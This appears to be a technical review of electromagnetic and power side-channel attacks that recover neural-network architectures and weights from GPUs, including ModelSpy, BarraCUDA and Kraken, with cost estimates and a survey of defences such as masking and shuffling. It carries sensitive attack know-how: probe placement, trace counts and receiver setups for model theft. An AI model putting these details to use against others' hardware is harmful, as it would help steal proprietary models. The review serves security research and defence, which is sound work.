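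The card deliberately varies its clock frequency, which spread the carrier's energy over several megahertz. Because the variation repeats in a fixed pattern, an attacker can learn the pattern from a similar card and undo it. Doing so concentrates the energy in a narrow band again, where a filter can separate it from the noise. Filtering without this step removed some of the features that identify a layer.

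The researchers recorded two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, from 2 m away, both in the open and through a 16 cm drywall partition. They identified the main layers by eye. A convolution layer starts with tall spikes as the card moves data, continues in an arc and ends with a gap, whereas a fully connected layer looks more even. Pooling layers were too short to recognise, but the researchers could infer them because pooling shrinks the image, so the next convolution took about half as long.

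Liang and colleagues also estimated a convolution layer's settings from its duration. For one input size, a layer with 64 filters took nearly twice as long as one with 32. But for a smaller input, moving the filters two pixels at a time instead of one more than doubled the layer's duration, even though it left only about a quarter as many positions to calculate. The GPU's software had probably switched to a different algorithm. An attacker therefore needs a table of measured times rather than calculated ones.

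CLAIRVOYANCE is preliminary work by its researchers' own account. It reports no accuracy rate for whole networks and no blind test, in which the person reading the trace would not know which network was running. The abstract describes an attack from several metres, but the measurements were taken at 2 m.

### ModelSpy

In February 2026, Xiao and colleagues presented ModelSpy at the NDSS security conference. It uses a neural network instead of a person to interpret the signal, and it recovers the layers and settings of networks it has not seen before.

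The attacker's receiver is tuned near 5 GHz, just below the main Wi-Fi channels. The five graphics cards the team tested have memory clocks above 6 GHz, higher than the receiver could tune, but their memory activity was visible anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. The researchers attribute this to abrupt steps in memory traffic, which spread a signal's energy over a wide range of frequencies.

This explanation may be incomplete. In the researchers' formula, the strength of the spread signal is inversely proportional to its distance in frequency from the carrier. At 1 GHz from the carrier it would be 1,000 times weaker than at 1 MHz, so another carrier on the card may be involved. The attack works either way, but engineers would need to locate the source to shield it.

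As on the Edge TPU, there are far too many possible networks to try them all. With only five types of layer, a 100-layer network has about 10⁷⁰ possible layer sequences. The same layer can also look different from one network to the next, because the GPU's software chooses among several ways to calculate a convolution. In one 12-layer example, it used one method for layers 5 to 8 and another for the rest.

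ModelSpy therefore needs a great deal of training data, and radio recordings are slow to collect and label. Memory logs are easier to collect and label because an attacker can run a network on their own card with Nvidia's profiling software, which records the memory traffic together with the layer that is running. Memory traffic and the radio signal rise and fall together, so the researchers trained ModelSpy mostly on memory logs.

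They used logs from 2,300 networks for this first stage, adding random noise to make them more like radio signals. They then continued the training with radio recordings of 260 other networks and tested the result on another 260. They ran all 2,820 networks ten times on each of the five cards, for a total of 141,000 runs. Using the memory logs raised the share of time steps the system labelled correctly from 92.5% to 97.6%, which removed about two-thirds of the errors.

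The trained system first summarises the whole recording so that it can use the context around each moment. It then labels each time step with a layer type. Finally, 11 small networks estimate the settings, and for each layer the system takes the most common value across its time steps.

A TPUXtract attacker has to record new templates for every layer, but a ModelSpy attacker does nearly all the work beforehand. ModelSpy's recordings of the victim averaged 0.12 seconds.

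### Accuracy at one metre

The team tested Nvidia's RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti with the antenna 1 m from the computer. Across the 260 test networks, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of time steps correctly and got 94.0% of hyperparameters right. Maia and colleagues' method, which was designed for the much cleaner signal at the power cable, labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly after retraining on the same radio signals.

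As in the work on the power cable, long layers count for more in the first figure because they fill more time steps. The results are weaker when checked layer by layer, with an average normalised Levenshtein distance of 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. The distance was 0.046 for variants of AlexNet, which has few layers, and 0.20 for ResNet-101. At a distance of 0.20, a list of 300 layers would need about 60 corrections.

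If an attack has a 94% chance of getting each setting right and the errors are independent, it recovers a network with 50 settings entirely correctly about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Accuracy was at least 89.6% for convolution and transformer layers, but 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, an older sequence-processing design whose many short operations are hard to tell apart.

A copy can be useful without being exact. Xiao and colleagues trained reconstructions of VGG, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, and each came within 1 percentage point of the original's accuracy. The researchers used the originals' training data, which an attacker might not have.

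### Distance, walls and unfamiliar cards

The researchers tested other conditions on the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 unfamiliar networks each time.

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
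| Busy Wi-Fi router 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

At 7 m, the share of correct time steps fell to 42.3%. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 m. Their abstract gives this distance in the same sentence as the 97.6% accuracy, which was measured at 1 m. A preliminary test with a more directional antenna worked from over 10 m.

The antenna and receiver fit in a backpack, and the researchers suggest that an attacker posing as a maintenance worker could walk down the corridor outside an office. The wall tests support this only at short range, because none of them combined a wall with a long distance. Zhan and colleagues measured a loss through concrete equivalent to moving the antenna about 1.6 to 2.7 times as far away. An antenna 3 m from the computer with a concrete wall in between would then receive about as much signal as one 5 to 8 m away in the open, roughly where ModelSpy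 stopped working. The loss may be greater at ModelSpy's higher frequency.

To measure how much knowing the victim's card helps, the researchers trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on another. On average, it labelled 91.6% of time steps correctly when both cards came from Nvidia's 30 series and 85.5% when both came from the 40 series. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its full results table supports this order.) When the cards came from different generations, the average was 70.5%, and ModelSpy got only about 68% of the hyperparameters right.

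Accuracy also depends on the software the victim uses. A system trained on networks running in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library, labelled only 66.9% of time steps correctly when the victim used another library, TensorFlow. Training on both raised this to 95.0%. An attacker can prepare for common combinations of GPU and library by training on them, but has to collect data for each one.

### What the architecture is worth to an attacker

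Xiao and colleagues measured how much a stolen architecture helps an attacker make adversarial images, which carry small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. The attacker designs these images on a stand-in for the victim network. The table shows how often the images fooled each of five victim networks on CIFAR-10, with five stand-in architectures tried for each.

| Stand-in | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet-34 | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
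|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set of five architectures | 17% | 31% | 42% | 41% | 24% |
| ModelSpy's reconstruction | 44% | 49% | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Victim's true architecture | 47% | 49% | 68% | 58% | 59% |

The reconstruction raised the success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points over the mixed set, from about 31% to 54%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories instead of 10, the gain was 19.8 points. The reconstructions did nearly as well as the true architectures.

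The comparison probably overstates how much ModelSpy helps an attacker. The researchers call the mixed set an ensemble, but its results match the average of the five stand-in networks' separate scores, so an attacker who picked one of the five at random would do equally well on average. Images designed to fool several networks at once usually transfer better than that, so an attacker who used them would gain less from ModelSpy.

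The benefit of reconstructing the architecture also depends on how well the attacker could have guessed it. Against the vision transformer, stand-ins with any of the other four architectures succeeded 20% of the time or less, while the reconstruction reached 59%. Against ResNet-34, a ResNet-101 stand-in succeeded 60% of the time, and the reconstruction added only 4 points. An attacker who can guess the right family of networks from a company's publications may not need to measure the GPU's electromagnetic emissions.

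### What ModelSpy has not shown

Like TPUXtract, ModelSpy does not recover weights, which require different measurements and far more of them. Its list of layers also does not show which earlier layers' outputs a ResNet adds together.

The test networks were new to ModelSpy, but the researchers had generated them in the same way as the training networks. ModelSpy has difficulty identifying types of layers missing from its training data, such as convolutions with even-sized filters. The researchers suggest adding more examples to the training data, which requires the attacker to think of the unusual design first.

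All the test runs in the ModelSpy paper processed at least 64 inputs at once. Many real systems process one at a time, such as a car that has to react to each camera image. Smaller batches give the GPU less work, which weakens the signal. Maia and colleagues proposed small batches as a defence, and Liang and colleagues could not tell layers apart with three images of 28 × 28 pixels. ModelSpy may do better than these earlier methods, but the paper does not report tests on small batches.

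The five cards were mid-range consumer models, each running in an ordinary desktop computer. Press reports of attacks on "AI servers" go beyond this evidence. A data centre may have hundreds of identical GPUs running side by side in metal racks, and their signals would overlap. Many server GPUs also use stacked memory beside the processor instead of separate chips around the board, so they may radiate differently.

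Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, each handling part of the network. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the GPUs' signals with several antennas, but leave this for future work. They did test BERT, an early language model. They also show recordings labelled "Llama" and "ChatGPT" with visible repeating patterns, but do not report reconstructing either model's architecture. OpenAI has not released the models behind ChatGPT for use on other people's GPUs, so the "ChatGPT" recording probably came from a smaller, related model.

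### Reading power and heat from a shared GPU

An attacker who rents time on the victim's GPU can monitor its power draw and temperature without an antenna, because Nvidia's cards measure both and ordinary users can read the sensors with the company's standard monitoring tool. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

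In their scenario, a cloud provider has divided one GPU among several customers. Each customer gets separate computing units and memory, but the sensors measure the whole card. The attacker therefore needs an account on the same physical GPU as the victim, but not administrator rights or access to the victim's model.

The researchers first tested translation models on a laptop GPU. In these models, an encoder reads the whole input at once and a decoder writes the output one word at a time. Each new word gives the decoder more text to process, so the power draw rises in steps. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps.

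The team then moved to an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card, and recorded two minutes of power and temperature readings for each run. The tool supplied only about seven readings a second, too few for Energon to follow individual layers. ModelSpy, by comparison, analyses 10,000 time steps a second. Energon probably recognises a model mostly by how much power the model draws and how quickly it heats the card.

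A classifier trained on these readings identified the number of attention heads in nine custom transformers with 100% accuracy. For eight published language models, it named the right family 89% of the time on average. Half of these models belonged to one of the four families, so always guessing that family would be right 50% of the time. Within Meta's family, the classifier always found the right number of layers, but it had only two models to choose between. These results show that an attacker can tell known models apart, but not that the attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar one, as ModelSpy attempts.

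The classifier still identified the language model's family 89.25% of the time on average when the researchers ran a large matrix calculation alongside the model on the same card. But they started their recordings with the card at 28 °C, a condition an attacker on a busy cloud server could not arrange. The A40 also does not support MIG, the Nvidia feature that divides a GPU in the way their scenario assumes. The experiments therefore show that the card's sensors reveal what is running on it, but they do not test whether a customer inside one partition could read those sensors.

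Chaudhuri and colleagues also built a substitute for a translation model, using the numbers of layers and attention heads that the attack can recover. Its translations scored about 93 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the reference text. The score barely changed when they tried three different sizes for a part of the network that the attack does not reveal, so a high score doesn't show that the substitute has the same architecture.

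The researchers reported the leak to Nvidia, which replied that providers should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses, including GPUs divided with MIG. Providers can do that without changing the hardware, whereas the card itself emits the radio signals that ModelSpy records.

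## Recovering a network's weights from a GPU, 2023–2026

ModelSpy infers a network's layers from how a GPU's radiation changes between operations. To recover weights, an attacker needs a signal that also changes with the numbers the GPU multiplies. Maia and colleagues found no such signal in the magnetic field around a power cable. Published attacks on GPUs before 2023 had recovered architectures but no weights.

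### Why parallel threads should hide a weight

On the microcontrollers that Batina and colleagues attacked, each stretch of a trace corresponded to one weight. A GPU runs the 32 threads of a warp together, and each thread can multiply two pairs of 16-bit numbers in one instruction, so a nearby probe can record the combined effect of 64 multiplications.

If N sources contribute equally and independently to a signal, each one's correlation with the total is 1/√N. For 64 parallel multiplications that is 0.125, even without other noise. The number of traces an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so running them in parallel can require up to 64 times as many traces.

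According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), an attacker targeting parallel hardware must either predict the combined effect of all the weights processed together or use a probe local enough to measure a single unit. The computation needed for the first option grows quickly, because one 8-bit weight has 256 possible values but four have 4.3 billion combinations.

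The GPU's scheduling also makes the weights harder to recover. Each processing unit has its own registers, and Nvidia does not publish how the GPU assigns warps to units. If a warp runs in a different unit each time, the same number ends up in a different part of the chip and may produce a different signal. The clock also drifts, so the same calculation appears at slightly different points in different traces.

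### BarraCUDA

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported the first recovery of weights from an Nvidia GPU in *BarraCUDA*. They used a Jetson Nano and a tiny network with two convolution layers, each with a single filter of five weights. Collecting and processing 15 million traces took 10 days. They presented a fuller version at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, which attacked the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, a published image network, and added a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano.

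The attacker has physical access to the device, knows the network's architecture and can see the random inputs it processes. The researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the boards with a fan. On the Jetson Nano they placed the probe between two capacitors in the power supply, because this was easier than finding one of the several spots on the chip that also worked. On the Orin Nano the same probe picked up no GPU signal above the chip but picked one up between nearby capacitors.

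They also had to find out how the GPU adds up its products. Nvidia does not publish the source code of TensorRT, the software that ran the network, but anyone can translate its compiled code back into readable instructions. These showed that the GPU builds each output as a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ·xⱼ

Here w is a weight, x is an input and s is the total so far. The final total depends on every weight in the filter, too many to guess at once, but each step adds only one unknown. An attacker who has recovered the earlier weights knows sⱼ₋₁ and can test guesses for wⱼ alone. With 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are 35,330 candidates.

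The signal comes from the register that holds the running total. Suppose it contains 12, the weight is 7 and the input is 3. The new total is 33, so the register changes from 001100 to 100001, flipping four bits. If the attacker guesses a weight of 6, the predicted total is 30, or 011110, and only two bits flip. Over many inputs, correlation analysis separates the two guesses.

### Finding the right moment

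A trace of the first layer of the 16-bit EfficientNet contained 400,000 measurements, only a few of which depended on any one weight. The researchers found these measurements with leakage tests on a device they controlled, comparing traces for a fixed weight with traces for a random one. For the first weight, 30,000 traces were enough to show a leak near the start of the convolution.

About three in 400,000 measurements of pure noise would exceed the usual threshold of 4.5, so the team also checked, for a few weights, that the signal at the chosen moments correlated with the predicted totals.

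| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Candidates per weight | 35,330 | 256 |
| Convolution layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |

Recovering a weight on the Orin Nano took about 300,000 traces on average. The attacker collects one set of traces and reuses it for every weight.

The number of weights the attack recovered is unclear. Horváth and colleagues list 9,564 parameters for the Jetson Nano. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which three of the BarraCUDA researchers co-wrote, gives 864 weights for the first layer and 288 for the second, a total of 1,152. It also describes a simulation that exactly recovered 86% of the first-layer weights and 76% of the second-layer weights, and calls this consistent with BarraCUDA's results. BarraCUDA therefore probably recovered most, but not all, of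 these weights. The network was untrained, and its weights were random numbers.

Running more threads hid the weights less than expected. Processing 16 images at once instead of one raised the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover the weights. A scheduler issues instructions for at most 32 threads at a time, so the extra threads mostly make the computation longer.

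In the 8-bit format, one instruction adds four products to the total, so the attacker faces 4.3 billion combinations of weights. If three of the four inputs are zero, only one weight matters. An attacker can set the network's own inputs to zero, but deeper layers are harder to attack because they receive their inputs from earlier layers. The researchers suggest collecting more traces and keeping those in which the right three inputs happen to be zero, since ReLU makes zeros common. If each input were zero half the time, one trace in eight would qualify, and 300,000 useful traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

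Nvidia, which the team notified in September 2023, rated the vulnerability as low severity and recommended that users prevent physical access to secure systems.

### Predicting a whole warp

BarraCUDA predicted the activity of one thread and treated the rest as noise. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues (2026) predicted the combined activity of many threads that use the same weight. They attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, which do more work in parallel than the CUDA cores BarraCUDA targeted, and ran the GPU at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

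In the first layer of their test network, one Tensor Core instruction combines 16 sets of inputs with weights from eight filters. It produces 16 × 8 = 128 results, which the threads of the warp write to their registers at about the same time. Sixteen of these results use the same weight with different inputs, so the attacker adds up their Hamming distances:

P = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

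The table shows the calculation for four results instead of 16, with a true weight of 7 and an attacker's guess of 6.

| Old total | Input | New total, weight 7 | Bits flipped | New total, weight 6 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 33 | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 27 | 4 | 26 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 37 | 3 | 33 | 2 |
| **Sum** | | | **14** | | **9** |

If all 128 results contributed equally and independently, a prediction for one of them would correlate with the total signal at no more than 0.09. A prediction for 16 of them could reach 0.35, a correlation four times higher, so the attacker would need about one-sixteenth as many traces.

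The team located the GPU's streaming multiprocessors by photographing the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and then searched for a signal only around them. Every active multiprocessor leaked, though some did not leak every weight.

The same weight also appears at several moments in one trace, because a filter slides over the image and is applied to new inputs at each position. To reduce the number of traces needed, Horvath and colleagues added the measurements from two or three such moments, squared the sum and compared the result with the sum of the predictions. Cryptographers combine moments in a similar way to defeat masking.

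### How much better is Kraken?

Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. With three statistical moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

BarraCUDA averaged about 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same model of board, although Horvath and colleagues compare their averages with a figure of millions for BarraCUDA. Kraken's average is either the same as 300,000 or a third of it, though Kraken's target ran faster and did more in parallel. The result of 10,000 traces is a much larger improvement, but it comes from a single weight, and the benefit depends on how many useful moments leak at the probe's position.

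Kraken's weights were easier to isolate than those of an ordinary network. Each result depended on four weights, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to search for one weight at a time. They expect searching for all four together to take more traces.

### Why the first layer is the easy part

Simulations in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* contradict Horváth and colleagues' expectation that attacking more layers would not require more traces. The simulated attacker had the exact number of bits that flipped, without noise. The paper tested how many traces this attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

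| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. In the same simulation, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key.

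Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover partly because a network discards information as it works. An image classifier turns many different photographs of cats into nearly the same internal numbers, but correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. The simulations worked better with natural images than with the random inputs that earlier attacks used, because natural images produced more variety in the deeper layers.

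Rounding can also prevent exact recovery of the weights. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format can only represent numbers about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 10 and the next product is 0.003, the total stays at 10. Every candidate weight that gives such a small product leaves the register unchanged, so no number of traces can distinguish them. Even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight of the small network exactly.

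The same rounding often limits the damage that a slightly wrong weight does to the recovery of later ones. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched their original values again within a few steps.

Realistic noise makes the attack much harder. The researchers estimated that BarraCUDA's noise was about 850 times as strong as the effect of one flipped bit. At that level, 12 million simulated traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0 were enough to recover 34% of the weights exactly in the first layer and fewer than 2% in the second. The simulation predicted one running total at a time, as BarraCUDA had. Kraken's sums would give a stronger signal, but nobody has tested them on a complete trained network.

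### Llama from one metre away

The Kraken paper describes a test with an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090 and a pane of glass between them. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.

Each token the model generated appeared as a separate block in the trace, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens. The first token always took longer than the rest. Leakage tests with 50,000 traces showed that the signal depended on the inputs, and tests with 300,000 showed that it depended on a single weight. In some of these tests the card processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, which probably strengthened the signal because every copy caused the same changes. A real server would be processing different texts.

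The researchers then tried to recover weights from the query, key and value matrices, which the model's first layer uses to work out how tokens relate to one another. One Tensor Core instruction adds eight products before it writes a result, so each result depends on eight weights. The team assumed it already knew seven of them and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. It used 4,000 different inputs and recorded each 500 times to average out noise, for a total of 2 million traces.

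The attack ranked the true weight first only in the query matrix. Four wrong candidates scored higher in the key matrix, and 11 did in the value matrix. A random ordering would place the true weight in the top 12 only about once in 425 attempts, so the leak is real. One million traces recorded from 25 cm without glass gave better results than 2 million recorded from 100 cm through glass.

Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting this leak is not yet practical. An attacker would also have to know what text the victim's GPU was processing and make the GPU process the same inputs hundreds of times.

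### Without the seven known weights

If none of the eight weights is known, guessing all of them together means searching 8 × 16 = 128 bits, which is impossible. Horvath and colleagues suggest splitting the result into two parts:

result = w₈·x₈ + (w₁·x₁ + … + w₇·x₇)

If the attacker can keep the inputs x₁ to x₇ constant while x₈ changes, the part in brackets is always the same unknown number. That number has 32 bits and the weight adds about 12, so the search covers about 44 bits, or 22 trillion combinations. (The 12 bits come from the 5,106 candidates. The paper says these include every value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 in size, but the count matches a lower limit of 10⁻⁶. With the printed limit there would be about 8,500, which would make the search less than twice as long.)

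In a language model, the attacker cannot vary one number while keeping the other seven constant, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers and a different token changes the whole list. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to force the numbers to a constant value with a laser aimed at the chip, but doubt that this is practical. Otherwise, the attacker would have to measure the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which the Kraken team did not attempt.

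The ResNet-18 simulation gives a rough idea of the computing cost. It tested about 35,000 candidates for each of 11 million weights against 200,000 traces, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, and cost more than $5,000. Testing 22 trillion combinations against 4,000 averaged traces takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ comparisons for a single weight, which would cost nearly $6,000 at the same price per comparison. A better search might reject most combinations early, but it would have to cut the cost greatly to make the attack affordable.

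If the attacker could isolate each weight from its neighbours, the search would need only 5,106 × 4,000, or about 20 million, comparisons. Recovering a billion weights would then cost about $1,300. The cost therefore depends much more on whether the attacker can isolate the weights than on how many there are.

### Why LoRA is the likelier target

With LoRA, a company that adapts an open model such as Llama leaves a large matrix of weights W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

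W + B·A

Suppose W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million weights. If B and A are each 8 numbers wide, they contain 2 × 2,000 × 8 = 32,000 weights, or 0.8% as many, and the attacker can download the rest.

The table applies the prices above to different targets. It assumes that 2 million recordings are enough for every weight, which is optimistic for deep layers.

| Target | Secret weights | Cost if each weight is isolated | Cost with a 44-bit search per weight |
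|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA additions to one matrix | 32,000 | 4 cents | $180 million |
| The whole matrix | 4 million | $5 | $23 billion |
| A model the size of Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | $1,300 | $5.6 trillion |

Horvath and colleagues argue that an adversary with enough computing power could carry out the 44-bit search because LoRA involves few weights. By this estimate, the search would still cost $180 million for a single matrix, and a developer might adapt many matrices in a language model. LoRA cuts the cost by a factor of 125 in this example, but the attacker still needs a way to isolate the weights.

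Starting from a public model also means the attacker knows the architecture without measuring it, and can run the same model on the same type of card to find the moments that leak. The public weights give a close estimate of the inputs to each deep layer. An attacker copying a wholly secret model has to calculate these inputs from the weights already recovered, including any errors in them.

The saving is less certain if the developer merges the additions into the original matrix before running the model, a common way to make it faster. The card then never handles B and A separately, and nearly all 4 million weights differ slightly from the public ones. The attacker would still normally need to recover only about 32,000 of them, because the difference between the two matrices has such a simple structure that eight complete rows and eight complete columns usually determine the rest. The public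 values would also leave only a few likely candidates for each weight, but those candidates would be very close together, and neighbouring values were the hardest to tell apart in the simulations.

The experiments in the Kraken paper used Llama's original weights, so none of them recovered LoRA weights. Horvath and colleagues note that the argument also applies to attacks with a probe next to the chip, where their method is much more efficient. The most exposed models would therefore be adapted open-weight models on devices that a buyer can physically open. Even on those devices, the method that recovered the 288 weights would not work unchanged on a language model, because it relied on setting three out of every four inputs to zero.

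## Protecting AI hardware: techniques, costs and official guidance

Most techniques for protecting AI chips come from cryptography, where engineers have spent decades trying to stop smart cards from leaking their keys. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) divides them into masking and hiding. Masking randomises the numbers inside the chip so that the signal no longer depends on the secret. Hiding makes the signal harder to use without changing the numbers, for example by evening it out or changing its timing. An attacker can generally overcome hiding by taking more measurements, while masking is provably secure under certain conditions.

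### Splitting a weight into two shares

Suppose a masked chip multiplies a secret weight of 7 by an input of 3, using 8-bit numbers that wrap around to 0 after 255. Before each multiplication, the chip draws a random number and subtracts it from the weight. The random number and the difference are two shares that add up to 7. The chip multiplies each share by 3 and adds the products.

| Random share | Other share | First product | 1 bits in it | Second product | 1 bits in it | Sum |
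|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 21 |
| 50 | 213 | 150 | 4 | 127 | 7 | 21 |
| 200 | 63 | 88 | 3 | 189 | 6 | 21 |

The answer is always 21, but the number of 1 bits in each product changes from run to run. Whatever the weight is, each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255. An attacker who applies correlation analysis to only one product therefore learns nothing about the weight.

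Adding up many products is easy, because the chip can keep a separate running total for each share. Activation functions such as ReLU are harder. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, but neither share shows whether the real total is negative. The chip must find the sign without combining the shares, which takes special circuits and more random numbers.

An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares. As a rule of thumb, this squares the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the attack needs about 100 times as many traces. If the correlation starts at 0.01, the attack needs about 10,000 times as many. Masking therefore works best on chips that are already noisy. Designers can also use more shares, and *BlackJack* (2023) notes that an attacker has to analyse all of them together to recover the secret.

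Masking takes more time if the chip handles the shares one after another, and more chip area if it handles them side by side. Dubey and colleagues built the first masked hardware for neural networks, *MaskedNet* (2019), on an FPGA. It processed the shares in sequence, which increased the time for a calculation from 3,192 clock cycles to 7,248. It also hid the sign bit instead of masking it. Their later design, *BoMaNet* (2020), masked the entire network and took only 3.5% longer, but needed 5.9 times the chip area. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports similar figures for another design, which took 3% more time and used 5 to 7 times as much of the FPGA's logic and storage.

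MaskedNet and BoMaNet ran binarised networks, whose weights take only two values, and ordinary weights are harder to mask. On processors without special circuits, masking slows the computation. *BlackJack* cites one masked CPU implementation that was 141 times slower, and a modified processor design that roughly doubled the running time.

Nobody appears to have published a masked neural network running on a GPU. Horvath and colleagues expect masking or shuffling to hinder attackers who have a probe at the chip, but they did not test either.

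Masking is also difficult on a GPU. The shares cancel exactly only if numbers wrap around, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded instead. Adding a large random share could cause a small product to be lost in the rounding. Engineers could first convert the network to whole numbers, but the GPU adds up 8-bit products in a 32-bit total, so the shares would need 32 bits too. The only whole numbers Tensor Cores multiply are 8-bit, so each masked multiplication would take several ordinary ones.

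### Shuffling the order of operations

Correlation analysis compares the same moment across thousands of traces, so it works poorly if the chip does something different at that moment each time. A chip that uses shuffling processes the neurons of a layer, or the multiplications within a neuron, in a new random order for every input.

Shuffling the order of operations slows an attack but does not make it impossible, and it protects most when there are many operations to reorder. If a weight can be used at any of 16 moments, its correlation with the measurements at each moment falls to a sixteenth, and an attacker who looks at a single moment needs about 256 times as many traces. Adding the measurements from all 16 moments reduces this to about 16 times.

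Shuffling can also add very little overhead. The *BlackJack* design shuffles operations in hardware on a small ARM chip, which adds 0.56% to running time and 2.46% to chip area. *ShuffleV* (2025) applies the idea to a small open-source processor called Ibex. On the unprotected processor, an electromagnetic attack recovered every byte of an AES key with at most 1,050 traces. With shuffling, which reduced speed by 3.1%, the attack recovered 5 of the 16 bytes in one run and 4 in another, even with a million traces.

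An attacker who has 5 of the 16 key bytes still faces 2⁸⁸ possible keys, far too many to try, but partial recovery can be useful against a neural network. *ShuffleV* protected all the weights in its neural-network test only after the researchers also inserted dummy instructions, which slowed the processor by 41.8%.

An attacker who learns the random order can put the traces back in order, so the shuffling routine must not reveal it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a version of the standard shuffling algorithm that resists side-channel attacks.

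Shuffling also leaves the timing of activation functions unchanged, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), so an attacker could still tell a quick ReLU from a slow sigmoid. A separate defence makes these times harder to analyse. In a microcontroller test described in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), this defence added 2.8% to 11% to the running time of a layer with 4,096 neurons.

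These results may not apply to larger chips. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* recommends masking and shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once, since a chip that runs every neuron in parallel has no order to shuffle. It also argues that the noise parallel hardware produces gives it some natural protection. Kraken weakened that protection by predicting the combined activity of many threads.

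The timing of GPU work already varies unintentionally, because the scheduler does not always run a group of threads in the same clock cycle. Horvath and colleagues largely overcame this by averaging the signal over three to five cycles. To withstand such averaging, deliberate shuffling would have to spread the work over a much longer period.

### Decoy networks and jamming

A GPU can run a second, meaningless neural network alongside the real one, so that an eavesdropper receives a mixture of both signals. Xiao and colleagues suggest this as a defence against ModelSpy, their attack that reads a network's layers from radio waves. They cite earlier work in which dummy inferences reduced electromagnetic leakage, but they did not test the defence against ModelSpy.

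The main drawback of a decoy is the computing time it uses. A decoy as large as the real network would use about half the GPU's capacity, so a company would need twice as many GPUs for the same work. A smaller decoy may not help much. Chaudhuri and colleagues could still recognise language models while a matrix calculation ran alongside, although they used the card's own slow sensors rather than an antenna. A decoy that always does the same thing is probably the weakest kind, because an attacker could learn its pattern and subtract it.

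Jamming adds radio noise outside the computer. Xiao and colleagues' tests with a busy Wi-Fi router give an idea of the effect. At 1 m, the router cut ModelSpy's share of correctly labelled time steps from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at 2 m it made almost no difference.

The router was a weak jammer because it transmitted around 5.18 GHz while the attacker's receiver listened at 5 GHz. A transmitter tuned to the attacker's frequency should do better, but the attacker could then switch to another frequency, since the GPU's signal is detectable anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. The receiver needs only about 8 MHz of that range, so a jammer that was equally strong across all 1,000 MHz would need 125 times the power required for a single 8 MHz band.

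Such a jammer would also disrupt Wi-Fi, as Xiao and colleagues warn, because most of the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band lies in the same range. For this reason, and because many countries prohibit deliberate jamming, a jammer is a poor choice for an ordinary office.

### Metal and distance

Metal shielding around a computer weakens the radio waves it emits. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists shielding as an expensive defence that adds very little delay. Horvath and colleagues write that shielding would solve the leakage problem in the far field without masking or shuffling.

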